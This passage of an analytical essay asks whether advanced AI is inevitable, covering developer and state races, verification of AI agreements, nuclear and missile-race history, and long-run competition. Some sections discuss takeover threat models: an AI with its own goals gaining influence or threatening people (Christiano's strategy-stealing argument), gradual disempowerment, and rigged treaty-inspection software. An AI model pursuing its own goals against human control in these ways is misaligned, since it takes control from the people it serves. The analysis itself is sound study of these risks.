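The size of AI's advantage supports the determinists' case more than any other condition, at least if AI adds twenty percentage points to annual growth rather than two. How soon a technology earns money also matters. Governments have found it easiest to abandon projects that cost money for many years before they earned any, such as nuclear-powered aircraft. AI developers can sell each generation of models while they build the next, so they have a reason to continue at every stage.

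But advanced AI may have a better substitute than Barnett and colleagues allow, in the form of weaker AI. A country that refused to build superintelligence could still use AI systems that design drugs, write software and tutor children. If these provided 80% of the benefit, the country would give up only the other 20%. This argument works for prosperity but less well for defence. If a rival's superintelligence could defeat any army, weaker AI would not be enough, and the country would need either a protector or an agreement it could verify.

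Very few organisations can train the most advanced AI models, because very few companies can supply the hardware. As of 2026, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. Governments have been much less successful at controlling the finished chips than the machines used to make them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

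The number of developers close behind the leaders also grows quickly. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. If the leading developers stopped, many others could reach the same level within months, unless they depended on the leaders for ideas. An agreement that covered only today's leaders would soon cover too few developers. This is a bigger problem for a long pause than for pauses of a few weeks, like those that AI developers made in 2026.

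Better methods would also make violations harder to detect. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,600 in four years. Satellites that can find a data centre with 100,000 chips could easily miss one with 1,600. An agreement would probably slow this progress, since researchers need computing power to test new methods, but would not stop it.

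Inspectors would also need to find out what the chips in a visible data centre are doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check, including security features built into the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify rules for projects that use thousands of chips. But many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat. AI verification in 2026 is better than biological weapons verification was in 1975, when governments hardly tried, but much worse than the measurements that caught the producers of CFC-11.

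AI also has no equivalent of the ozone hole. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by about a hundred experts, describes wide disagreement about whether people could lose control of AI, with some experts thinking it implausible and others likely. An accident can shape opinion for many years. AI Impacts observes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster of 2011. But people may draw the wrong lesson from an accident. Much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to abandon nuclear power, when it was a good reason to design safer reactors.

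Holding back AI may also require a much higher standard of success than holding back earlier technologies did. Suppose thirty countries agree not to build something, and each has a 1% chance of breaking the agreement in any year. After twenty years, we should expect five or six to have broken it. That would be a respectable result for an agreement on nuclear weapons. But if a single violation is enough to cause a global disaster, the agreement succeeds only if all thirty countries comply for all twenty years, and the chance of that is about 0.2%. With three capable countries instead of thirty, the chance would be about 55%. If one dangerous AI system could threaten everyone, keeping the number of capable actors small would matter more than any other condition.

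### What a delay can change

History can't show that people have given up a technology for good, because every refusal so far could still turn out to be a delay. Somebody could build a CFC factory or try to clone a person tomorrow, so a society that wants to hold a technology back has to keep refusing it.

Some delays become permanent in practice because the alternatives improve in the meantime. Nuclear power at first became cheaper as companies built more of it. According to AI Impacts, rules and public opposition reduced construction from about 1970, so engineers learned less about building reactors cheaply and safely. Solar and wind power meanwhile became much cheaper, and in many places a new reactor can no longer compete. A delay to AI seems less likely to become permanent, because computing power would probably keep getting cheaper during it.

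A temporary delay can still change the outcome if it changes who gets a technology first. If Germany had built an atomic bomb in 1944, it would have mattered very little that the United States was going to have one in 1945. By contrast, Britain's export ban may have made some mill owners richer by giving them a few more years without foreign competitors, but the world ended up with much the same machines.

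Holding a technology back can also give people time to prepare. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss precautions, and the US government issued safety rules in 1976. The research then continued and led to cheap insulin and many other drugs. The halt caused only a short delay and no loss of technology, and the rules were in place before any serious accident.

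How much a delay helps depends on what people do with the time. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance per year of learning how to control superintelligence, and somebody will build it in five years. The chance that they are ready in time is about 23%. If an agreement delays superintelligence by ten years, the chance rises to about 54%. A one-year delay would raise it only to about 26%.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. If they are right, some people who could have been saved would die during a delay. But suppose each year of waiting loses 1% of the total benefit of superintelligence, failing to control it would bring no benefit, and a ten-year delay would more than double the chance of controlling it. Waiting ten years would then be clearly better, despite reducing the benefit by 10%.

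The result depends heavily on the 5%. If researchers can learn little about controlling superintelligence until they have systems close to it, waiting ten years now might achieve almost nothing. In that case, a shorter delay later, with more capable systems to study, could achieve more, though more countries and companies might by then be able to break the agreement.

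## How believing in inevitability affects the outcome

Few people will work for a delay they think is impossible. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence whatever happens has little reason to propose a treaty and some reason to build it first. When it speeds up, the rival notices the new data centres and speeds up too. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

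People who expect a technology to arrive will race to build it when they also believe that coming first matters a great deal and that a rival is trying to come first. Someone may be sure that AGI will exist by 2040 and still see no need to hurry, if they think the second country to get it will do nearly as well as the first. Governments can easily misjudge a rival's aims, because they can see what it builds but not why.

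Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China is determined to build superintelligence first. If it is, there is a 90% chance that they will see a surge in Chinese data centres. If it isn't, but is afraid of the United States, the chance is 60%. When the officials see the surge, they should raise their estimate from 50% to 60%. But they may forget that their own programme frightens China, and assume that there was only a 10% chance of a surge if China wasn't determined to be first. They would then raise their estimate to 90%.

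### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that uses the episode to warn people who work on AI, explains that Germany decided against a large programme in June 1942. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The United States went ahead with the Manhattan Project, which at its peak took 0.4% of national income.

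The Americans couldn't have known about the German decision in 1942, but they knew by the end of 1944. That November, a scientific team following the Allied armies captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb, left within weeks. He seems to have been the only scientist who resigned for that reason. In July 1945, Szilard collected 70 signatures for a petition asking that the bomb be used against Japan only as a last resort, but it had no effect.

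Fear of Germany started the Manhattan Project, but by late 1944 the project could continue without it. The government had built the factories and was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. If AI follows the same pattern, learning that a rival isn't racing may change very little once a country has spent the money.

The project also helped to create a real rival. American physicists had stopped publishing research on fission to keep their results from Germany. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin that such research had disappeared from Western journals, and that this probably meant secret work on a bomb. Soviet spies supplied better evidence, and the Soviet Union soon began a programme of its own.

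*Are you really in a race?* suggests that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because a country at peace would not have spent so much on them. A decade may be an overestimate, since British scientists had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was practical, and the Cold War would soon have given both superpowers a reason to pay for one.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite six weeks later. American analysts predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a military think tank, was so sure a war was coming that he didn't join RAND's pension plan.

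New intelligence in 1961 came as a shock because it showed far fewer Soviet missiles than the several hundred that had been feared. Ellsberg recalled a count of four, against about forty American ones, while the official estimate that September was 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the fear himself by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

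The United States then deployed about a thousand intercontinental missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that it would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. His admission is good evidence that a false belief changed what a government did, because he had made many of the decisions. The Soviet Union then built up its own force and had more of these missiles than the United States by about 1970, roughly a decade after Americans first feared a Soviet lead. The American missiles were one cause of that buildup, and another was the Soviet leadership's embarrassment over Khrushchev's retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962.

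*Are you really in a race?* estimates that the false alarm brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. This is plausible for how many were deployed, but less so for when they were invented, because Eisenhower had made them a top priority in 1955, two years before the Soviet test.

The essay looks for races driven by mistaken fears, so it can't show how often such fears are mistaken. It also gives an example of the opposite error. American analysts thought the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets had one four years after Hiroshima.

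### How people talk about AI

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses, many from technology companies, gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach divided the testimony into passages, usually about three lines long, and grouped them by the ideas they expressed. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America should build it in line with American values.

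William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of the pause some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach argues that senators picked up such ideas from industry. That may be true in general, but Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third.

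Leach did all the sorting alone and gives examples instead of counts, so the study can't show how common each idea was. Blumenthal's remark was also a correct forecast, because no leading laboratory adopted the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. He still wanted strict rules, and in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to have a licence. Congress never passed the proposal.

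Leach also notices that companies describe AI as inevitable but warn that regulation could hold it back. The companies could answer that AI is inevitable worldwide, and that regulation would only drive it out of the United States. That answer is consistent, but it depends on a foreign rival being willing and able to take over.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three manifestos by people who agree on very little, and call all three deterministic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments halt its development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to make everyone better off unless regulators obstruct them. The Distributed AI Research Institute expects AI to deepen existing injustice unless communities gain power over research.

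This is doubtful, because all three manifestos use the word "unless" and describe what will happen if people don't take the advice. Oldenburg and Papyshev have better evidence in a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. They acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers.

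### Whether China is racing

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has since called the story of a US–China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, explains why.

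China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, partly because the population is ageing. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious national effort to build AGI would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies say they want AGI, but they have much less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

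*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a similar argument, that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also doubts that the United States and China are racing yet. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found that China did not appear determined to race, and urged the United States not to provoke it into one.

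This is fairly good evidence that China has no crash programme to build superintelligence, but it doesn't rule one out. A government might leave such a programme out of its published plans, and American chip controls may be part of the reason Chinese companies spend less. China could also become a serious competitor by following closely, without trying to be first.

There is a little evidence that American talk of an AI race has affected the debate in China. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one person's remark, but if others had the same experience, the plan weakened the people most likely to slow AI development in China.

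### From talk to conduct

People may talk about a race without acting on it, or use such talk to justify what they already wanted to do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation. Senators of both parties did say at a hearing in May 2025 that America had to beat China. But an administration that dislikes regulation would probably have cut it even without a rival to cite.

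The same belief has also supported opposite policies. Transformer reports that President Biden's officials restricted the sale of advanced chips to China so that it couldn't reach AGI first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Both policies were meant to win the race, so a government that believes it is in a race still has to decide how to respond.

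Invoking competition with China does not always work either. Lawfare describes lobbyists and advertisers who used it to argue for a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against one in July 2025. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he gave other reasons, chiefly that it covered only the largest models.

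Private statements are usually better evidence of what people believe than public ones. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and a few months later the company merged its two main AI research groups.

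Altman's email to Musk was meant to persuade him, and OpenAI's founders had other motives too, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI exists only because its founders feared Google. Still, it comes closer than any speech to showing the full feedback loop, in which people who thought someone else would build AI anyway founded OpenAI to build it, and OpenAI then made Google hurry.

### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

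Many AI developers reason as Altman did in that email, and they are often right that one refusal would achieve little. If twenty equally good teams are at work, one team's refusal might delay the result by perhaps ten days. A single engineer's refusal usually matters even less, because the employer can hire someone else.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, could get a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more enthusiastically. Judged only by its consequences, taking the job seems right. Williams thought this left out the important fact that George would spend his life on work he thinks is wrong.

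Even if only consequences matter, George's reasoning doesn't apply to everyone who uses it. He would fill a job that exists whether or not he takes it, but the founders of a new AI company add a competitor. After 2015, two organisations were trying to build AGI instead of one, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model an extra team usually makes the race more dangerous.

The reasoning that someone else will build it anyway also fails when many people use it at once. Suppose ten developers would each prefer to stop if enough others did. The first would stop alone, the second would stop if one other had, the third if two others had, and so on. Once the first stops, all ten do. If the first kept building because it believed someone else would anyway, it would be wrong, because the other nine would have stopped if it had.

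Now suppose the first developer also wants to see one other stop before it does. All ten then carry on, although the other nine have the same views as before. Each is right that the others will continue, but all ten would stop if they could agree to do it together. An outsider who saw only the race might think that nothing could have prevented it.

Even a ten-day delay can matter if the stakes are high enough. Take the earlier example, in which researchers have five years and a 5% chance per year of learning to control superintelligence, and suppose that everyone will die if they aren't ready. Ten more days would raise the chance that they are ready by about a tenth of a percentage point. Among eight billion people, that would save about eight million lives on average. But about 1.7 million people die every ten days, and a superintelligence that people could control might save many of them.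 These figures could easily be wrong, but someone who expects AI to save or destroy billions of lives can't consistently say that ten days make no difference.

A longer delay can mean that different leaders are in power when a technology arrives. *Are you really in a race?* asks what might have happened if nobody had built an atomic bomb until after Stalin died in March 1953. Early proposals for international control of nuclear weapons failed partly because of Stalin's distrust and partly because the United States had little interest in them. A later Soviet leader might have been more willing, but the United States' lack of interest would have remained an obstacle.

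A careful developer may also do some good by building advanced AI before a reckless one does, and this is the best reason for a cautious person to join the race. But people tend to think well of their own intentions, so several companies may each race because they believe they are the most careful, and at most one of them can be right.

### Whether determinist talk does harm

MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) argued against claims of technological inevitability in the early years of the web. It observed that forecasters who claim to know where technology is going can sell books and lectures, while their audiences get the comfort of thinking that the future is already decided and that they can find a place in it. The danger is that people who ought to help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology will leave those decisions to others. The essay warned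 that a trend will probably become inescapable if everyone thinks it is.

Critics of AI companies think the companies benefit in the same way. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that presenting AGI as a tool for global dominance makes enormous investments look necessary and helps companies shape their own regulation. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

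In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe acknowledged the critics' point that treating AGI as inevitable takes away citizens' power to imagine alternatives. He answered that people who want to shape history shouldn't start with "a naive model of what's possible". Some efforts meet an equal opposing force and others have lasting effects, so people need to tell them apart before choosing where to put their energy. Dafoe now works for an AI developer, but he has made this sort of argument since he was a student.

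In 1998, *Prophets of Inevitability* mocked journalists for assuming that electronic tracking was already too entrenched for any general remedy. Companies now track people far more closely than they did then, as the journalists expected. But the European Union passed a strong data protection law in 2016, which the journalists' fatalism would have discouraged. The most accurate view in 1998 would have been that tracking would grow and that laws could still limit it.

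None of these critics measured whether hearing that a technology is inevitable makes people less willing to act. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving half of a group of voters an article that calls AI inevitable, giving the other half the same article without that claim, and then asking everyone to sign a petition for regulation. Some readers might well become more active out of alarm.

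Dafoe's answer is strongest for facts that don't depend on what people expect, such as how much computing power it takes to train a model. Whether rivals will race does depend on what they expect. In a stag hunt, where a little over a one-in-three chance that the rival will wait can be enough to justify waiting, both developers will race if everyone believes a forecast that they will, and both will wait if everyone believes a forecast that they will wait. Either forecast would be accurate, so a forecaster whom both developers trust can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy alone.

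If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, developers will race whatever they expect others to do, so only a forecast of a race could come true, and withholding it wouldn't prevent the race. But if developers would stop if they trusted one another, predicting a race could help cause one. Anyone who announces that a race is inevitable ought to know first which situation developers are in.

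## Where lasting competition would lead

If the race ends with machines that can do nearly all human work, the purpose of that work will still be an open question. Premise 5 of the determinist argument is that competition determines this too, because societies whose institutions or values hold them back keep losing ground to the rest.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition has pushed the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The baseline is the world the most powerful actors would have made if they could have chosen its course before the competition began. A compromise between rival visions doesn't count, even if it leaves everyone dissatisfied, because the rivals chose it. Competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election, doesn't count either.

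An evolutionary future could still be good, since competition might happen to produce something people like. The test is whether anyone could choose it beforehand. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that later approval isn't enough, because whoever lives in a future will probably find it reasonable. If digital workers evolved to love work, they would be content with a world of constant work that their makers would have hated.

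Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate states could agree to do the same and hold each other to it. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors and survive.

No state has ever ruled the whole world, but a new technology might let one country overtake all the others. By Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and he suggests a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. That last figure looks too high, because the ratio of Britain's output to everyone else's rose about 17-fold, and the same increase would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Even 95% might not be enough for conquest if the other 5% had nuclear weapons.

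A world government would also have to last. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing in each century, it would survive for 10,000 years on average, which is very short compared with how long the Earth can support life.

Agreements can work without a government, at least on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were exhausting their waters. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, and the fishers policed the system themselves.

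States find this harder because they can't easily commit to how they will act later. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the land. But the land would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

Assadi considers several remedies, including deposits that a country would lose if it cheated and robots that both sides would build together to enforce a treaty. A 2015 programming contest suggests how one side could rig such robots. Contestants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads, and the software had to look honest to expert judges while secretly helping one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could keep its weapons while pretending to dismantle them.

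The ocean defended the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands against farmers for thousands of years, and some of them still live by hunting and gathering. Distances in space might one day protect whole civilisations. Eventually, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies out of each other's reach.

### A lower bound

Assadi turns these conditions into a probability. Let W stand for a world government, C for strong coordination between states and D for a strong defensive advantage. Then

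P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no W) × P(no C | no W) × P(no D | no W and no C),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world government has a 50% chance of arising. If it doesn't, strong coordination has a 40% chance, and if that fails too, a strong defensive advantage has a 30% chance. The chances that each is missing are then 50%, 60% and 70%, and

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21,

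so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. It could be higher, because a world government might collapse or never use its power to restrain competition. Assadi adds that anyone who expects extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI to come first should reduce the result. With a 20% chance of one of those, 21% becomes about 17%.

The bound depends on the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are missing. If it were only 60% likely, the bound would fall from 21% to about 13%. The assumption may well be false, since a small competitive disadvantage can survive for thousands of years, as the selection equation implies. A defender could reply that "strong" coordination or defence means whatever is strong enough to stop competition from deciding the outcome. That makes the assumption nearly true by definition, but the probabilities become much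 harder to estimate.

The probabilities also depend on each other. States that distrust one another too much to form a world government may be bad at keeping agreements as well. If this lowers the chance of coordination from 40% to 10%, the bound rises to about 32%.

Assadi wants to show that someone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. He doesn't defend any particular number. The confidence needed in each condition is lower. Giving each a chance of about 64% brings the bound below 5%, and about 79% brings it below 1%. Still, few people could defend even 64% for each of three conditions that have never yet held worldwide.

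### What competition might select for

We can't infer from the bound what an evolutionary future would be like, but Nick Bostrom tried to describe one in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined digital minds that hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because the programs do it better. If the programs aren't conscious, the process could end in a rich and busy civilisation with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

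In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds stay conscious but stop having fun. Humans joke, dance and make art partly to show off, and a good joke is hard to make without a quick mind. A digital worker could prove its ability with a test score instead. Workers that didn't play would then have more resources for copying themselves. Both scenarios depend on consciousness and play using a lot of a mind's resources. Nobody knows whether consciousness does, or whether a mind could do difficult work without it.

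The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what competition might do to a civilisation spreading through space. In his model, each colony uses the resources of its star system to launch ships, most of which are lost on the way. Let *N* be the number of ships a colony launches and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive. Each colony then founds

G = N/A

new colonies on average. Suppose colonies at the frontier launch 1,000 ships each and one in 500 survives, so *G* is 2. A hastier group could leave after building only 500 ships. It would found just one new colony per generation, but each generation would come sooner, so it would pull ahead and become the new frontier. Any frontier where *G* is above 1 can be overtaken like this. The process stops only when the colonists at the front are moving as fast as they can without dying out, with nothing left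 over for any other purpose.

According to Hanson, this result requires that the colonists' values differ or be able to change, and that each colony be free to act on its own values. It also requires that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so that whoever arrives first gets them, and that the process run for long enough. *Space races* questions whether the last requirement would be met. Hanson's colonists make short hops, which leaves time for many generations. Crossing ten billion light years in hops of ten light years would take a billion generations, but hops of a hundred million light years would take only a hundred, giving selection far less opportunity to change anyone's values. Hanson (2008) also writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

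Digital minds could evolve much faster than colonists. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines scanning human brains and running them as software. Because anyone could copy a good worker cheaply, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of the hardware. Suppose the population doubles every month, and half of the minds spend on music 2% of what they could have invested in making copies. By the selection equation, the music lovers would fall from 50% of the population to 1% in about 28 years.

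But this couldn't happen through growth alone. By the same sum, twenty-eight years of monthly doublings would multiply the population by about 10^100, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Growth would have to stop within a few years, and after that the music lovers would lose out only if others could take their hardware or outbid them for it. Those who owned their hardware securely could go on listening. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on who owns the hardware as well as how cheaply minds can be copied.

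Most people today are far from facing this kind of pressure. They can have few children or restrict nuclear power without threatening their survival. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" and expects it to end. Economies have grown faster than populations for two centuries, but the laws of physics probably set a best way to do most things. Once engineers come close to it, growth has to slow. If the population kept rising, incomes would fall back toward subsistence. Assadi adds that new technology has kept changing which practices are advantageous before selection could take full effect. He finds these arguments plausible but not conclusive, since people might keep having small families. Digital minds are the more serious worry, because a few enthusiasts could copy themselves billions of times.

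Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* gives a more familiar example, in which a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm installs one, each earns $700. If one owner then turns his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699 each. Whatever the others do, each owner is $299 better off without a filter, so they all go without and earn nothing.

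This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but Alexander draws a more general conclusion. When people compete for one thing, they have a reason to sacrifice anything else they care about to get more of it, and those who refuse fall behind. He names four things that have limited this so far: there are often resources to spare, there are physical limits to what people can do to each other, firms and politicians need to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate. He fears that technology will weaken the first three. For example, slave owners had to let their slaves sleep, but a digital worker would not need sleep.

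Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the loss of what people care about through such competition. The future could still be worth something after this loss, but Assadi worries that the best possible futures may be many times better than merely good ones, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if what wins were always what is best. Selection also produced much of what is good in the present world, so what wins and what is best can't be entirely unrelated. He warns that efforts to prevent value erosion might achieve little, since anyone who takes the danger seriously already doubts that deliberate decisions shape history. Some efforts could also do harm, particularly attempts to create a world government, which might become a tyranny with no outside rivals to overthrow it.

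### Gradual disempowerment

One version of value erosion could begin with today's institutions, long before there are digital civilisations or interstellar colonists. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the world without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the army, governments and companies could neglect people and still prosper. Those that kept consulting people would be slower than competitors that didn't.

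The losses would also reinforce each other. As people earned a smaller share of income, they would have less money to spend on politics, and governments would have less reason to protect what they still earned. AI would also write more of what people read and watch, and so influence what they asked for. Alexander's third restraint, the need to please people, would therefore weaken every year.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to notice what is happening and resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers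 did. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions for absorbing the shock.

Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected breakthrough in AI are strong enough to redirect its development. People who react to a forecast of disempowerment could therefore prevent it, though reacting to a forecast of a race can help cause one.

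His criticism is fair, but his historical examples give it little support. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines from spreading. The screenwriters did better because the studios still needed them, but a strike is useless against an employer who no longer needs the work. Suppose protests succeed only while people do at least half of the work that matters, and their share starts at all of it and shrinks by a tenth each year. They would then have between six and seven years to win lasting protection. Resistance could prevent gradual disempowerment if it came early, but people may not feel much need for it until later.

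Competition between countries also limits resistance, because a country that slows AI down alone may have to give up its protections. The divergence between countries that Jedlička describes would last only if the differences in growth were small or the slower countries were safe from attack. He concedes that the future might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that governments might suppress the unrest.

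### Whether good values can keep up

All these scenarios assume that caring about anything except winning is a handicap. Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that the handicap could be almost zero for an expanding civilisation. He imagined two civilisations that start to colonise the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

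The Eudaimonians can also expand as fast as possible and wait until they have reached the most distant galaxies before they start creating happy lives. Until then, their probes only need to carry an instruction for what to do at the end. Each probe must already carry engines, fuel, factories and a vast amount of information, and Shulman guessed that the extra instruction might slow it by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts and arrive about four days later. Differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. If the two civilisations started with equal shares, each would end up with about half of the universe.

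The argument works only if the race ends. It would end because galaxies are moving apart, and only those within a few billion light years are close enough to reach. In an infinite universe without that limit, even an advantage of a trillionth would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals. The argument also requires the Eudaimonians' values to stay the same for billions of years. Shulman points out that computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which animals can't do with their genes.

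In the comments on Reflective Disequilibrium, one reader agreed with the argument but thought it required a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human. Another reader doubted that the Eudaimonians could defend the systems they had reached. If they couldn't, they would have to keep spending everything on weapons, and the happy lives would never begin. Someone also has to build probes with the instruction, although it brings the builder no profit.

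Values that restrict how people run the race could slow them much more than values about what to do at the end of it. An instruction to create happy lives later takes up very little space, but a rule against destroying inhabited planets, or against making probes that suffer, could be a much larger handicap. If such rules slowed the Eudaimonians by 1% instead of a trillionth, they would be a hundred million light years behind by the end.

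The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in 2019 about the nearer future. Suppose 99 groups of people each control 1% of the world's resources, and an AI with its own goals controls the remaining 1%. If every group can copy whatever strategy the AI uses to gain influence, then all 100 players are in the same position and each should expect to end up with 1%, so people would keep 99% between them. Christiano called the premise that people can always copy the AI the "strategy-stealing assumption", after an argument mathematicians use about games such as Hex, and he listed many ways it could fail. For example, people need food and breathable air, so an AI could threaten them in ways they couldn't threaten it. It may also be easier to build an AI that makes money than one that understands what its owners really want.

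The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addressed the problem in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He takes strategy-stealing seriously but doubts that good people can always use it. A decent group won't deceive, enslave or kill to keep up with a ruthless one, which can do anything the decent group can. Decency has some competitive advantages, since people prefer to trade with partners they trust. But a ruthless group that expects to need its partners for a long time can behave decently until it no longer needs them. Good people could try to stop ruthless competitors by force, but this might require a dangerous concentration of power.

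How much of this matters depends on how large the handicap is and how long the competition lasts. If people with good values start with 99% of all resources, the selection equation gives the share they have left:

| Growth given up each year | After 50 years | After 500 years | After 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 99% | 98% | 40% |
| 2 percentage points | 97% | 0.4% | Almost nothing |
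| 20 percentage points | 0.4% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Shulman's case would be in a row far above the first. Hanson's colonists, who give up everything except speed, are what remains after a very long competition. Someone who expects competition to make values converge must therefore believe both that good values are a serious handicap and that the competition will last long enough for the handicap to take effect.

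### When somebody wins

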